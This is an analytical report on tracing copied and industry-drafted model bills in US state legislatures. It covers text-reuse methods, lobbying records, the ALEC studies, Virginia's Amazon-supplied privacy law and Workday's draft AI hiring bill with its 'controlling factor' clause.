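Shared mistakes are useful evidence of copying because two people rarely make the same one independently. Reuters spells an Amazon lobbyist's name "Meade Spotts", while *Laboratories of Capture* spells it "Meade Spoots", so a later article about "Spoots" very likely relied on that report. Similar mistakes in a bill include a cross-reference to a section that does not exist and a definition of a term that the bill never uses. Some mistakes also show the direction of copying. An Ohio bill that gave enforcement to a "Civil Rights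 Department" would probably be copied from a California text, since California has an agency of that name and Ohio's is a commission. Drafting offices correct most of these errors, so a lack of errors does not show that a bill is original.

Checking which text is more complete can also help. Pham and colleagues compared the Lawyers' Committee's model with the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, sentence by sentence. The two run in parallel almost throughout, except that the bill lacks the model's whole title on data security. The simplest explanation is that the Senate drafters left it out, which fits the dates, since the model is nine months older. Length alone would be weak evidence, because an organization can also take a short bill and add a title to it. A definition in the shorter text that only the missing part would need is better evidence.

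Comparing three bills can show more about which was copied from which than comparing two. Suppose that bills A, B and C belong to one family and that their wording differs in 20 places. In 11 places A and B match and C differs, in nine B and C match and A differs, and in none do A and C match and B differ. Either the text passed through B on its way between A and C, or A and C both copied B, and dates can usually decide between these. If all three pairings turn up often, each bill has changes of its own, and all three probably descend from a fourth text, which could be an unpublished model. Editors of ancient manuscripts use the same reasoning to trace copies. It becomes less reliable when a drafter combines several bills, which legislators often do.

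### Records that can name an author

None of these methods can show that a company wrote the earliest text in a family. That takes records of what people did.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying disclosure | A company paid people to influence legislation and, in some states, which bills | Whether the company favored the bill or wrote any of it |
| Testimony | The position a company took in public | What it did in private or through a trade group |
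| Leaked draft | The text a company was promoting | When the company wrote it and who received it |
| Emails released under public-records laws | Who sent which words to whom, and when | Anything said by phone or in person |
| Sponsor's statement | Who gave the sponsor the text | Where that person got it |

Lobbying disclosures are the most widely available of these records, but what they must include varies widely by state. The Wisconsin Ethics Commission's *Amazon.com Services LLC*, an entry in the state's lobbying register, lists the individual bills on which Amazon lobbied. Utah's disclosures omit spending, according to Zeng and colleagues. In Virginia, lobbyists need not name bills, although some do. VPAP's *HB2307*, a page from the Virginia Public Access Project, a nonprofit that publishes the state's political records, names 17 groups that reported lobbying on the state's 2021 privacy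 bill, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Volkswagen and a gas company. The list is no better evidence that Amazon drafted the bill than that the gas company did.

Heavy lobbying can point to a bill that industry opposed rather than one it helped write. Maine's legislature considered two rival privacy bills in its 2024 session. LD 1977 would have limited the data that companies may collect and let people sue them. It drew 256 lobbying reports, more than any other bill that session, including the state budget. Zeng and colleagues found that industry groups overwhelmingly opposed it. Lobbyists for Meta and Charter Communications, a cable company, had helped with the initial drafting of its rival, LD 1973.

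Testimony can also mislead. Amazon never took a public position on Washington's biometric bill, because trade groups it funded opposed the bill at hearings. An observer with only the hearing records would have missed the company.

Emails come closest to proof because they show the wording, the sender and the date. The emails behind Reuters' account of the Washington bill came from public-records requests. Some legislatures, including Massachusetts's, do not have to answer such requests. Lobbyists can also avoid writing anything down. Daniel Zolnikov, who sponsored Montana's 2023 privacy bill, received "technical" changes from national lobbyists by email and phone and never met them in person.

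Sponsors sometimes openly acknowledge that industry supplied their text. According to *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom The Markup (Feathers and Ng, 2022), Utah state senator Kirk Cullimore said that a lawyer for technology companies had sent him suggested language for a privacy bill, and "I introduced the bill as that". He would not name the lawyer. Public credit is often vaguer. In a press release for a California bill on automated decisions, a Workday executive was "pleased to have contributed to its development", which could mean writing a whole draft or offering a few comments.

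### Who wrote Virginia's privacy law

Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act is probably the best-documented case of a technology company drafting a state law. It gives consumers some rights over their data, but they cannot sue companies that violate it. Legislators introduced it on January 20, 2021, and both chambers had passed it by February 5, according to *Virginia Legislature Passes Comprehensive Privacy Law*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

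That November, Reuters reported that Amazon had written the bill. Dave Marsden, its sponsor in the state Senate, confirmed this and said that Spotts, a contract lobbyist for Amazon, had given him the text. Marsden thought Amazon chose him because he had helped pass an earlier bill it had drafted, on small delivery vehicles. He later told Feathers and Ng that an Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft. An Amazon disclosure for late 2019, published by VPAP, includes $54,000 for Spotts's firm. Amazon declined to discuss the drafting but said it supported the bill because it gave businesses certainty while protecting consumers.

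A sponsor has little reason to invent such a story, so it seems safe to conclude that Amazon supplied the text. It is less clear whether Amazon wrote it. Before the bill became law, Marsden had said it was based on "a little bit of California, a lot from the state of Washington", according to Government Technology's *Virginia Data Protection Proposal Will Land on Governor's Desk*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposed the bill, also traced it to Washington's privacy bill. Inside Privacy's lawyers thought the two bills had a similar framework but differed in important respects. Sabin reports in *Virginia’s Privacy Bill Could Be the Blueprint* that Marsden had also mentioned a group of stakeholders that helped with the drafting.

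These accounts are compatible if Amazon's lobbyist adapted Washington's bill. In that case, much of the wording is older than Amazon's draft, though some of it may still have come from industry. Zeng and colleagues describe Washington's 2019 bill as a version of the GDPR that technology lobbyists filled with exemptions, and report that a Microsoft policy director marked up the final draft and crossed out sections. Microsoft, Amazon and Comcast were also invited to closed-door negotiations over the bill, according to Biometric Update's *Advocacy groups slam closed-door negotiations with big tech*.

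Text comparison could separate these layers. A researcher would align Virginia's bill, as Marsden introduced it, with every version of Washington's bill up to January 2021. Matching passages probably came through Washington. The remaining sentences are the best candidates for Amazon's own drafting, although Marsden, the state's drafting office or another company could have written some of them. *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (Feathers, 2021) cites a report that Microsoft had given Amazon input. Only the file that Spotts handed over, or the emails around it, could settle who wrote the remaining sentences.

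The answer therefore depends on whether a study counts bills or words. Virginia's bill belongs on a list of bills that a company gave to a legislator, but the company may have composed only a small part of the text.

### The laws that followed Virginia's

The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, counted 21 broad state privacy laws as of June 2026 (ITIF, 2026). Many resemble Virginia's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that the passage of similar laws in red and blue states is "a statement on Big Tech's influence". But the privacy scholar Daniel Solove writes in *State Consumer Privacy Laws Are Being Corrupted by Lobbying* that the states are mostly "cutting and pasting" from one another. He also blames lobbying for weak laws.

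EPIC's reading has good support in some states. Connecticut's 2022 law closely follows Virginia's. Its sponsor, Maroney, acknowledged working out the final language in conversation with Andrew Kingman of the State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In Utah, a lobbyist for the same coalition helped Cullimore present substitute language for his bill. Feathers and Ng report that the coalition also asked Hawaii's legislators to drop a privacy bill because it differed too much from Virginia's law.

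Montana's 2023 bill is a hard case. Zolnikov modeled it on Connecticut's law, and Kingman privately urged him to abandon that model. Three months later, Kingman was promoting the same model in Maryland. EPIC's *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025) adds that the lobbyists wanted Montana to adopt Utah's weaker version. Software would correctly link Montana's bill to Connecticut's, Connecticut's to Virginia's, and Virginia's to the text that Amazon supplied. But Zolnikov chose the wording against the industry's wishes, so the bill isn't an example of industry drafting, even though a company may have written some of its sentences.

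An audit should therefore establish separately for each state who supplied the text. Counting every bill descended from an industry draft as industry-written could turn one well-documented case in Virginia into a dozen undocumented ones elsewhere.

### Predicting lobbying from a bill's words

Some researchers have tried to detect lobbying from a bill's text alone, without a model bill for comparison. Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, reasoned that if lobbyists obtain similar favors in many bills, those bills should have recognizable wording. They trained several programs to distinguish about 54,000 bills from Congress that appeared in lobbying disclosures from about 48,000 that did not.

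The best programs were right about 78 percent of the time, compared with about 53 percent for labeling every bill "lobbied." When the team kept only the lobbied bills with at least 50 recorded instances of lobbying, accuracy rose to nearly 89 percent. The team took this as a sign that intensive lobbying leaves clearer traces in the text.

Much of the success may come from recognizing what a bill is about. Lobbyists had worked on two-thirds of the health bills in the collection and only a tenth of the commemorations. By the study's counts, a program that always guessed the more common answer for a bill's subject would be right about 63 percent of the time. The phrases that counted most in one of the best programs fit this explanation. They include "congress appropriation", terms such as "flood insurance" and "cancer screening", and the surnames of members of Congress, presumably because those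 members sponsor bills that attract lobbyists. These phrases would not identify who drafted a bill.

A deeper problem is that the labels come from disclosures, which record that somebody lobbied on a bill, and companies lobby against bills as well as for them, as they did in Maine. Slobozhan and colleagues also ran their method on bills with no recorded lobbying and listed the 25 that most resembled lobbied ones. One was the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, with an estimated 99 percent probability of having been lobbied. That bill would have required companies to assess their automated decision systems for bias, so they had an obvious reason to lobby against it. The score is a plausible prediction of lobbying, but it would be badly misleading to read it as a prediction of authorship.

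Slobozhan and colleagues suggest that their method could help enforce federal disclosure law by flagging bills whose lobbying went unreported. This is a sensible use because an investigator can check each flag. A state version would need disclosures that name bills, so it would be easier to build in Wisconsin than in Virginia.

*Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) tried to link particular lobbies to particular members by comparing lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches. It looked for similar meaning and for statements in one that follow from the other. No list of true links exists, so the team checked its results against members' published meetings and against retweets between members and lobbies. Its best method scored 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. The overall pattern was also as expected, with center-left groups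 linked to social causes. But a member who has always supported a cause will sound like its lobbyists without any help from them, so similar views are weak evidence of influence and even weaker evidence of drafting.

To recognize industry authorship, a program would need to be trained on hundreds of bills whose drafters are known, including many that no company helped draft. Confirmed cases like Virginia's are few, and they became public because a sponsor talked or a reporter obtained documents. A program trained on them might recognize only the kind of drafting that becomes public.

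## Whose interests copied bills served

Researchers can avoid part of the attribution problem by starting from model bills whose authors are public, because they then know whose text was copied and can ask whose interests the copies served. Two teams have done this across the states. A newspaper team covered model bills from many groups from 2010 to 2018, and two political scientists covered only ALEC's from 1995 to 2013. In both collections, copies made up about 1 percent of all bills.

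### The newspapers' results

The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, reports that the newspapers counted 10,163 copied bills, and breaks that count down by the kind of group that wrote the model bill. *Industry and conservative special interest groups run wild in Virginia* (Vakil, 2019) gives the number of copies that became law.

| Group that wrote the model | Copies introduced | Share of copies | Copies that became law | Share that became law |
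|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,301 | 42% | 1,151 | 27% |
| Conservative | 4,012 | 40% | 811 | 20% |
| Liberal | 1,602 | 16% | 142 | 9% |
| Other | 248 | 2% | not reported | |

Industry groups wrote the models for 42 percent of the copied bills and about 55 percent of the copied laws. Bills copied from industry models passed about three times as often as those copied from liberal ones. Party control probably explains some of this gap, since Republicans held most state legislatures in those years. Dull titles may also have helped industry bills pass. The Center for Public Integrity describes "uniform minimum wage" laws that banned local minimum-wage increases, and says sponsors used the word "congruity" to present court rules that protected companies from lawsuits.

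The national total counts an omnibus budget that contains only parts of a model bill the same as a law that a trade group wrote in full. Urban Milwaukee's *Outside Groups Co-Wrote 47 State Laws* describes a review by the Wisconsin Democracy Campaign, an advocacy group, that used the newspapers' data to list the state's copied laws from 2009 to 2018. Several were omnibus budgets of this kind.

ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act is an industry-friendly model bill. Legislators introduced it in at least 32 states starting in 2012, and 12 states enacted it. It requires people with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, to file claims with compensation trusts before they can sue a company. That can take months or even a year, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. Their families can still sue, but for far less money. Mark Behrens, a lawyer who testified for the bill in at least 13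 states, said it only changed the timing of claims and protected companies that had done nothing wrong. He was a co-chairman of ALEC's civil justice task force and a paid consultant to an arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Colorado senator who called him as an expert told the newspapers he had not known about Behrens's connection to the Chamber.

### How the labels shape the split

The newspapers gave each bill one label, based on the mission or ideology of the group that wrote the model bill. Some conservative groups also promote bills that benefit industry, and the Center for Public Integrity explains that in those cases the team chose "the most dominant characteristic". The label therefore mainly describes the group, and a bill labeled conservative may still have been worth a great deal to a company.

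The team would have labeled two sets of model bills conservative if it had gone by the ideology of the group promoting them, the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank in Arizona. One set, promoted in four states, would strike down local limits on short-term rentals, and Airbnb supported the institute. The other, called "Right to Try," lets terminally ill patients take drugs that the Food and Drug Administration has not fully approved. Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a for-profit hospital chain, had approached Goldwater about the issue, and the chain's consultant came up with the name. The bill passed in 41 states.

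If a quarter of the conservative copies also served a particular industry, another 1,003 bills would join the 4,301, raising the share benefiting industry from 42 to 52 percent. If all of them did, the share would be 82 percent. The newspapers' statement that more than 4,000 bills benefited industry is probably based on the industry label, so it is best read as a low estimate. ALEC's model AI act is similarly hard to classify, because ALEC is a conservative organization but the act would lighten regulation for companies that sell products.

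The split also depends on which model bills the reporters could find. They are more likely to have missed drafts from companies than drafts from advocacy groups, so a fuller collection would probably raise industry's share.

An average over all subjects can also be misleading about any one subject. The Associated Press later collected more than 130 bills restricting gender-affirming care for young people and found that many were identical or very similar to model bills from conservative interest groups. Nearly all the language of one Montana bill appears in a model by the group Do No Harm. These models served an ideological cause rather than an industry, so the 42 percent figure cannot be used to predict industry's share of copied AI bills.

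### ALEC's models from 1995 to 2013

Companies help write ALEC's model bills by sitting with legislators on the task forces that draft them. ALEC's board then approves the bills. Hertel-Fernandez reports that companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000 a year to belong to ALEC, while legislators paid $50. ALEC maintains that legislators have the final say, but meeting minutes obtained by the *New York Times* show that corporate members sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators wanted. ALEC's senior director of policy said that outside sources, companies and lawyers write most of the bills. A bill copied from an ALEC model therefore has a good chance of containing a company's wording, although the model rarely identifies the company.

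In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin trained a two-stage classifier to find state bills that shared either the specific language or the underlying concepts of leaked ALEC proposals. They estimated that 10,370 bills introduced and 1,573 bills enacted between 1995 and 2013 were derived from the proposals, or about 0.8 percent of all introduced bills and 0.7 percent of all enacted ones. Legislators were especially likely to enact proposals on education, health care, and agriculture, energy and the environment.

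Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's total is very close to the newspapers' 10,163 only by coincidence. The newspapers counted near-verbatim copies of many groups' model bills over about nine years, while Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin counted looser matches to one group's model bills over 19 years.

About 15 percent of the introduced bills derived from ALEC's models passed. Dividing the counts by the percentages gives a passage rate of 15 to 20 percent for all state bills, so an ALEC bill was no more likely to pass than an ordinary one. This fits the idea that a model bill's main advantage is getting a proposal onto the agenda in many places with little effort, but it doesn't suggest that ready-made text helps much with the votes.

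ALEC claimed 826 introductions and 115 enactments for 2009, more than the classifier's yearly averages of about 550 and 80. An internal ALEC publication listed 231 enactments for 1995. Some years may have been unusually busy, and the classifier may have missed bills that legislators reworded. ALEC also had a reason to count generously, because it used its record to attract corporate members, telling them in one members' newsletter that "nowhere else can you get a return that high."

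### Which legislatures copy

Political science offers good support for the view of Squires, the reporter who explained copying by legislatures' lack of staff. In his 2014 article, Hertel-Fernandez argued that companies can influence legislators by giving them what they lack, without donations or threats. A legislator who wants to pass laws needs ideas, legal text, research and expert witnesses. ALEC supplied all of these, and reported in a publication from the early 1990s that it answered 100 to 200 research requests from legislators each month. On this account, model bills should do best where legislators have little time or money for policy work and already favor business.

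Hertel-Fernandez compared the 231 enactments of ALEC bills in 1995 with a survey of legislators from the same year. The analysis covered 49 states, since Kentucky's legislature did not meet. The median state enacted three ALEC bills, and the average was about five. His statistical model predicts 14 enactments where legislators spent the least time on policy compared with campaigning and constituents' problems, and about two where they spent the most. It predicts eight in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal one.

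Hertel-Fernandez also thought that a state's conservatism and its legislature's lack of professionalism reinforce each other. The predicted gap between the least and most professional legislatures, meaning those with the lowest and highest pay, staff budgets and session lengths, is 11 bills in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimated interaction is close to zero and the model multiplies its effects, so the same proportional change produces a larger gap wherever the starting number is larger. The analysis also relies on ALEC's own judgment of which laws were its work.

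The later study with Kashin found the same pattern without using ALEC's list. Legislatures with part-time members, few staff or short sessions introduced and enacted more bills that the classifier linked to ALEC. The two studies measured copying very differently, so their agreement is fairly convincing.

*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) measured copying between states. It compared nearly 400 enacted bills, on 12 policies that spread across the country between 1982 and 2014, with every earlier law on the same policy. Each bill's copying score was its highest similarity to any of those laws, from 0 to 100. On one index of professionalism, a law from New Hampshire, the least professional legislature, would have a copying score about 21 points higher than one from California, the most professional. On another index, the difference is 14 points.

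Staff budgets seemed to matter more than session length or pay, but Hansen and colleagues call this result suggestive because it lost statistical significance under a method with weaker assumptions. They also found that later laws contained more copied text, which they interpret as states settling on common rules. Part of the increase may be automatic. A state that acts fortieth has 39 earlier laws to resemble, so its best match will tend to score higher even if nobody copied anything.

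Their measure is a bag-of-words comparison, which is rather crude for this purpose. Oklahoma's 2011 "Stand Your Ground" law scored 88 for similarity to Florida's 2005 law, even though Oklahoma had extended the protection to people who use deadly force at work. Hansen and colleagues count this as an important change to the policy. A law can therefore score high even when the copying state made a real decision about its content.

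Outside groups' model bills also made laws more alike. Laws on the six policies for which the team found a model scored about nine points higher for similarity than the others, after allowing for other factors. Jansa and Garrett's earlier paper, *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (2015), found that many bills borrowed heavily from the models of groups across the political spectrum. The two political scientists doubt that states are still "laboratories of democracy" if they take their policies from the same few authors.

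*Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2022) casts more doubt on outside groups' importance. It compares over 2,400 state bills that challenge 12 national policies with more than 1,000 model bills. Legislators were more likely to write the bills themselves or borrow from other states than to use a model. This evidence is useful because one would expect outside groups to be active in opposing national policy. But any bill copied from an unpublished model would look as if legislators had written it themselves. A bill borrowed from another state may also contain wording that the other state took from a model, as Hansen and colleagues point out about their own data.

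Low copying does not mean low influence. Hertel-Fernandez notes that the political scientist Lynda Powell expected interest groups to have more sway in professional legislatures, where seats are worth more and campaigns cost more. Both could be right, because companies may supply text to legislators in New Hampshire and campaign money to legislators in California. Text reuse analysis would detect only the text. Some professional legislatures also see many model bills. In 1995 California's legislators introduced 41 ALEC bills, more than in any state except Illinois. Virginia enacted the most that year, with 21, and two decades later it ranked fourth for copied laws in the newspapers' data, with nearly 100, according to Vakil.

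### Which legislators copy

Hertel-Fernandez also examined who sponsored ALEC's bills in ten states in 1995. Republicans and conservatives were much more likely to sponsor them, as were junior legislators without policy leadership posts, who have less staff help. He later told the newspapers that such members know they are conservative and pro-business but do not yet know which bills fit those views, and that ALEC approaches them soon after their first election.

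Linder and colleagues found a related difference between the parties in state bills from 2008 to 2015. Among pairs of bills from different states, they compared about 20 million with Republican sponsors to about 21 million with Democratic sponsors. About 0.66 percent of the Republican pairs had alignment scores above 100, against 0.43 percent of the Democratic pairs. The difference was larger for scores above 5,000, but there was no reliable difference for scores above 1,000.

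The study attributes the result to differences between the parties. On this theory, Republican voters reward loyalty to a general conservative program, which transfers easily between states, while Democrats are a coalition of groups whose demands vary with local conditions. ALEC's network would produce the same pattern, and the study does not separate the two explanations. The left has also had a less steady supply of model bills. The State Innovation Exchange was a source for dozens of Minnesota bills, including an assault weapons ban, but its director told the Star Tribune that the group no longer provides model bills.

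A high count of copied bills may show only that a legislator signs many co-sponsorship memos. The newspapers found that Thomas Murt, a moderate Republican in Pennsylvania's House, had signed on to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator. He was the primary sponsor of only one, a workplace smoking ban from the State Innovation Exchange. Members of that House recruit co-sponsors with short memos that omit the bill's text and author. Murt said he would never have supported limits on lawsuits by asbestos victims, but one of the 72 bills protected a company from such suits.

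Some primary sponsors do not know where the text of their bills came from. Of more than 50 sponsors the newspapers interviewed, half said they knew they had sponsored a model bill. Twenty said they did not know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the text. Five insisted that the bill was their own work, even though several passages matched a model almost word for word. Some of these sponsors may have been hiding the source, but others may not have known that someone else had copied the text. Pennsylvania's nonpartisan drafting office often copies directly from models, according to its director. In Massachusetts, Representative Kay Khan first said that she and a colleague had written a bill taxing sugary drinks. After speaking to an aide, she said that the American Heart Association had apparently been "in the background helping us", the Center for Public Integrity reports.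 A sponsor who names an outside author, as with Virginia's privacy law, provides good evidence of where the text came from, but a denial is much weaker evidence.

### The case for model bills

Almost all the sponsors the newspapers interviewed either defended copying or had no opinion of it. Their best argument is that some laws work only if several states have the same one. An agreement that lets doctors and nurses practice across state lines is useless if each state writes its own terms. Tennessee senator Bo Watson made this point about an interstate licensing agreement. In a 2016 analysis of Arizona's bills, Wyloge, Jarvis and Price also noted that some model bills aim to make state laws uniform on technical subjects. Companies that sell in many states make the same argument, and uniform laws can benefit consumers too if compliance costs raise prices.

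The argument for uniformity is weaker when a law works just as well if other states don't adopt it. The newspapers noted that some legislators who defend states' rights against Washington also wanted identical laws across the states. Many of the copied bills imposed uniformity within a state by stopping cities and counties from setting their own rules on wages, plastic bags or home rentals. Whether that is good depends on the rule. A landlord with property in five towns may welcome uniform rules that the towns' voters may not want.

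Another argument for copying bills is that outside groups know more than part-time legislators. Many members are teachers or business owners for most of the year, while a specialist group may have studied a problem for a decade. "We should not spend all of our time creating the wheel," said James Sanders, a Democratic state senator in New York. The argument has some merit, but the same group supplies the text, the research and sometimes the expert witness, so legislators without staff, who most need the help, have nobody to check whether it is slanted.

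ALEC's chief marketing officer, Bill Meierling, argued that voters can punish legislators who put companies' wishes ahead of their constituents'. That would be a safeguard if voters knew where bills came from, but Murt's case suggests that even the sponsors sometimes do not know.

Many model bills serve the public, as their defenders say. Some of the copied bills required sex offenders to register, made it easier for members of the military to vote, or raised penalties for human trafficking. Like companies, health charities, gun-control groups and civil rights organizations write or promote model bills because passing a law state by state is expensive. Allison Anderman of the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control, told the newspapers that all laws are written this way.

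Consumer groups have had less success. The Repair Association publishes model bills that would make manufacturers supply the manuals, parts and software people need to repair phones and tractors. By the time the Center for Public Integrity wrote about them in 2019, opposition from companies such as John Deere, General Motors and Apple had defeated every bill. Small groups can afford to write a model bill, but they still need lobbyists to get it passed. This may be another reason liberal groups' models passed much less often than industry's.

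### Whether copied laws serve the public less well

Most of the studies measured who copied from whom, but Joshua Jansa and Robert Dorrell Jr. also asked whether copied laws work. Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) reports that they chose laws on bullying, youth vaping and organ donation, which nearly every state has adopted. They estimated how much of each state's text came from other states and compared this with results, using surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for bullying and vaping, and registration figures for organ donation. Copying was associated with about a 12 percent reduction in success, although a copied law still did better than no law.

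Jansa suggested that copying skips the negotiation in which a legislature hears from the people affected and fits the text to the state's own agencies. The study does not test that explanation, and low state spending could be another. Legislatures with little staff copy more, and states that spend little on their legislatures may also spend little on schools and health departments. Their laws might then achieve less even without copying.

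The result is also hard to apply to industry's model bills. Nearly everyone wants less bullying and more organ donors, so success means the same thing to a bill's author and to the public. But an insurer would consider the asbestos act a success if it reduced payments to victims. A copied law of this kind could work as its author intended and still be bad for the people it affects. To judge it, a researcher would have to compare the states that copied the model with similar states that dealt with the subject in their own way, and measure who gained and who lost.

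Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin came closest to measuring whose interests copied bills served. They report that enacting ALEC-derived bills lowered states' top income tax rates and increased income inequality. The direction is plausible, since ALEC favors tax cuts. But conservative legislatures enact more ALEC bills and would probably have cut taxes anyway, so it is hard to attribute the change to the bills.

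Referendums, when they happen, are a more direct test of what the public wants. Arizona's legislature gradually extended a school voucher program from children with disabilities to all students, drawing on models from the Goldwater Institute, ALEC and another group. In November 2018, voters rejected the final extension by 65 to 35 percent. One referendum is weak evidence about the other 10,000 copied bills, and voters sometimes reject laws that legislators wrote without help.

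Other model bills seem to have done little good or harm. Before "Right to Try", the Food and Drug Administration already had a program that gave about 1,000 patients a year access to unapproved drugs, and the agency approved more than 90 percent of requests. The newspapers could find few patients who had used the new laws.

The clearest harm from copying itself is error. In 2014 Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, a mistake that Hansen and colleagues report legislators had copied from an ALEC model bill. Indiana's 2015 religious freedom law combined provisions from South Carolina and Texas that together let businesses legally discriminate against gay customers, which neither provision had done alone. Legislators soon had to amend the law.

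## The first test on AI bills and the Workday model

The large collections of copied bills end in 2013 and 2018, before states had considered many AI bills. The first evidence on AI bills came from a reporter at The Record, which in March 2024 published a confidential draft bill that Workday had apparently shared widely with state lawmakers and their aides, and matched it to bills in six states. In January 2026, Pham and colleagues published the ACLU and Brown University study, which searched 1,804 bills for text from the same draft and from model bills by the Lawyers' Committee and ALEC. Because both efforts looked for copies of the Workday draft, the reporting provides a rough check on the software's results.

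### A draft in six statehouses

Nearly one in four U.S. job applications pass through Workday's platform, according to *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level* (Laufer, 2024), a set of company slides for state legislators. Rules on automated hiring therefore affect Workday directly. When the draft became public, the company was also defending a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who said its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday said the suit was without merit.

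The Record found language closely resembling central parts of the draft in bills introduced within six weeks of one another. The bill numbers come from He (2024), *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again*.

| State | Bill | Introduced, according to The Record |
|---|---|---|
| New York | S 5641 | January 8, 2024 |
| Washington | HB 1951 | January 8, 2024 |
| Connecticut | SB 2 | February 7, 2024 |
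| Rhode Island | H 7521 | February 7, 2024 |
| Illinois | HB 5116 | February 8, 2024 |
| California | AB 2930 | February 15, 2024 |

Chandler Morse, who led Workday's lobbying effort, told Maryland lawmakers in October 2023 that he had held "active" discussions in at least five state capitals. His colleague Jarrell Cook testified in Washington state that December, alongside executives from Microsoft and Salesforce.

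Two sponsors confirmed that Workday contributed to their bills. James Maroney of Connecticut said that executives sent him the model and that he considered the company's ideas. Clyde Shavers of Washington said he worked on his bill with Workday and other technology companies, and had also spoken to a California legislator whose bill Workday had helped to shape. In California, Workday's statement taking credit for contributing appeared in Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's announcement of AB 2930, which the company "enthusiastically" endorsed, according to Contra Costa News' *Bill Seeks to Eliminate Bias in AI Decision Making* (2024). The other sponsors did not answer The Record's questions. The evidence of Workday's involvement is therefore good in three states, but in Illinois, New York and Rhode Island it consists only of the bills' wording.

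Maroney objected to articles claiming that he and a Texas colleague were promoting "industry-written bills". *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) reports that he pointed out that industry was spending money to defeat the legislation. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, had bought advertisements and built a website against it. His point is fair, but it doesn't refute the articles, because technology companies disagreed with one another. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 2930, while Workday and Microsoft supported it. Bauer-Kahan told He that Microsoft's support "takes some of the wind out of the sails of opposition." A bill can contain one company's text and still face opposition from most business groups, so a count of bills with industry wording is a poor guide to what industry as a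 whole wanted.

### The "controlling factor" clause

The most disputed passage in the draft is part of its definition of an "automated decision tool", the only kind of tool to which the bill's duties apply. A tool qualifies only if it was developed and marketed, or modified, to be "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision", meaning one that materially affects a person's life, such as a decision on jobs, housing or health care. The Record found the clause, with slightly different wording, in all six states' bills.

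If software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter interviews the top ten, the employer can say the recruiter made the decision, although nobody looked at the other 490 applications. If that argument succeeds, the tool falls outside the definition and none of the bill's duties apply to it. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, called the clause "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation added that an employer that considered its tool exempt would not even have to tell workers it was using one.

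The fullest criticism is in an April 3, 2024, letter to Bauer-Kahan from 15 labor, consumer and civil rights groups, published by Consumer Reports (2024). The groups describe two easy ways around AB 2930. A developer could state in its marketing that the tool is not designed to be a controlling factor in any decision, and an employer could have a person approve whatever the software recommends. The groups also argue that the clause is narrower than existing civil rights law, which covers any decision that an impermissible factor influenced, and they asked for "controlling factor" to be replaced with "contributing factor."

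The letter cites research on New York City's law on AI in hiring, which has a similar limit. Few companies were carrying out the audits or making the disclosures the city requires. This is the only real-world test the critics offer, and it is suggestive at best, since companies may also be ignoring the law because they don't expect the city to enforce it.

Workday replied that lawmakers should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which "an informed human is in the loop" and remains accountable. The distinction is reasonable in principle, because a recruiter who glances at a score and then reads every application relies on the score less than one who reads only the top ten. But the company using the tool decides which description fits, and the draft provides for no independent audit. It requires impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves. Workday called these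 a "tried and tested tool" and noted that California's attorney general and Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance. Critics doubted that public offices had the staff or expertise.

The draft also gave workers no right to sue. According to Bedayn and colleagues, Workday argued that lawsuits would leave decisions to judges, many of whom are not technology experts, and could lead to inconsistent rules. Sorelle Friedler, a Haverford College professor who studies bias in AI, answered that suing is how Americans generally assert their rights.

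### How California's bill moved away from the model

AB 2930 was Bauer-Kahan's second attempt, after a similar bill, AB 331, introduced in January 2023, according to Fletcher's *CA Legislator to Revive AI Anti Discrimination Bill in 2025* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Key California Lawmaker Unveils AI Anti-Discrimination Measure* (2024) describes AB 331 as the only comprehensive state AI bill of 2023 and reports that it inspired other bills in 2024, so some of the six bills may have taken their wording from California rather than from Workday.

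He found the two California bills largely similar, apart from a few changes business groups had requested when they opposed the first one. The most important change removed individuals' right to sue, a deletion that text comparison would not reveal. Bedayn and colleagues report that Workday endorsed AB 2930 after this change. But He says Workday had also backed the 2023 bill, so the removal cannot fully explain the company's support.

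In April 2024, AB 2930 still followed the model on the main point because its definition required a tool to make decisions or be "a controlling factor" in them. *Automated decision tools* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for an April 16 hearing, gives this definition and lists Workday and Microsoft as supporters. The coalition that had written to Bauer-Kahan would support the bill only if she amended it.

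The August 15 text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024) lists seven rounds of amendments since April 22. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024) analyzes the June 24 version. By then the bill covered any AI system that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one, meaning an element "capable of altering the outcome of the process". The bill no longer required that the tool had been developed and marketed for that purpose. It also required employers to explain decisions afterwards and let people correct the data behind them.

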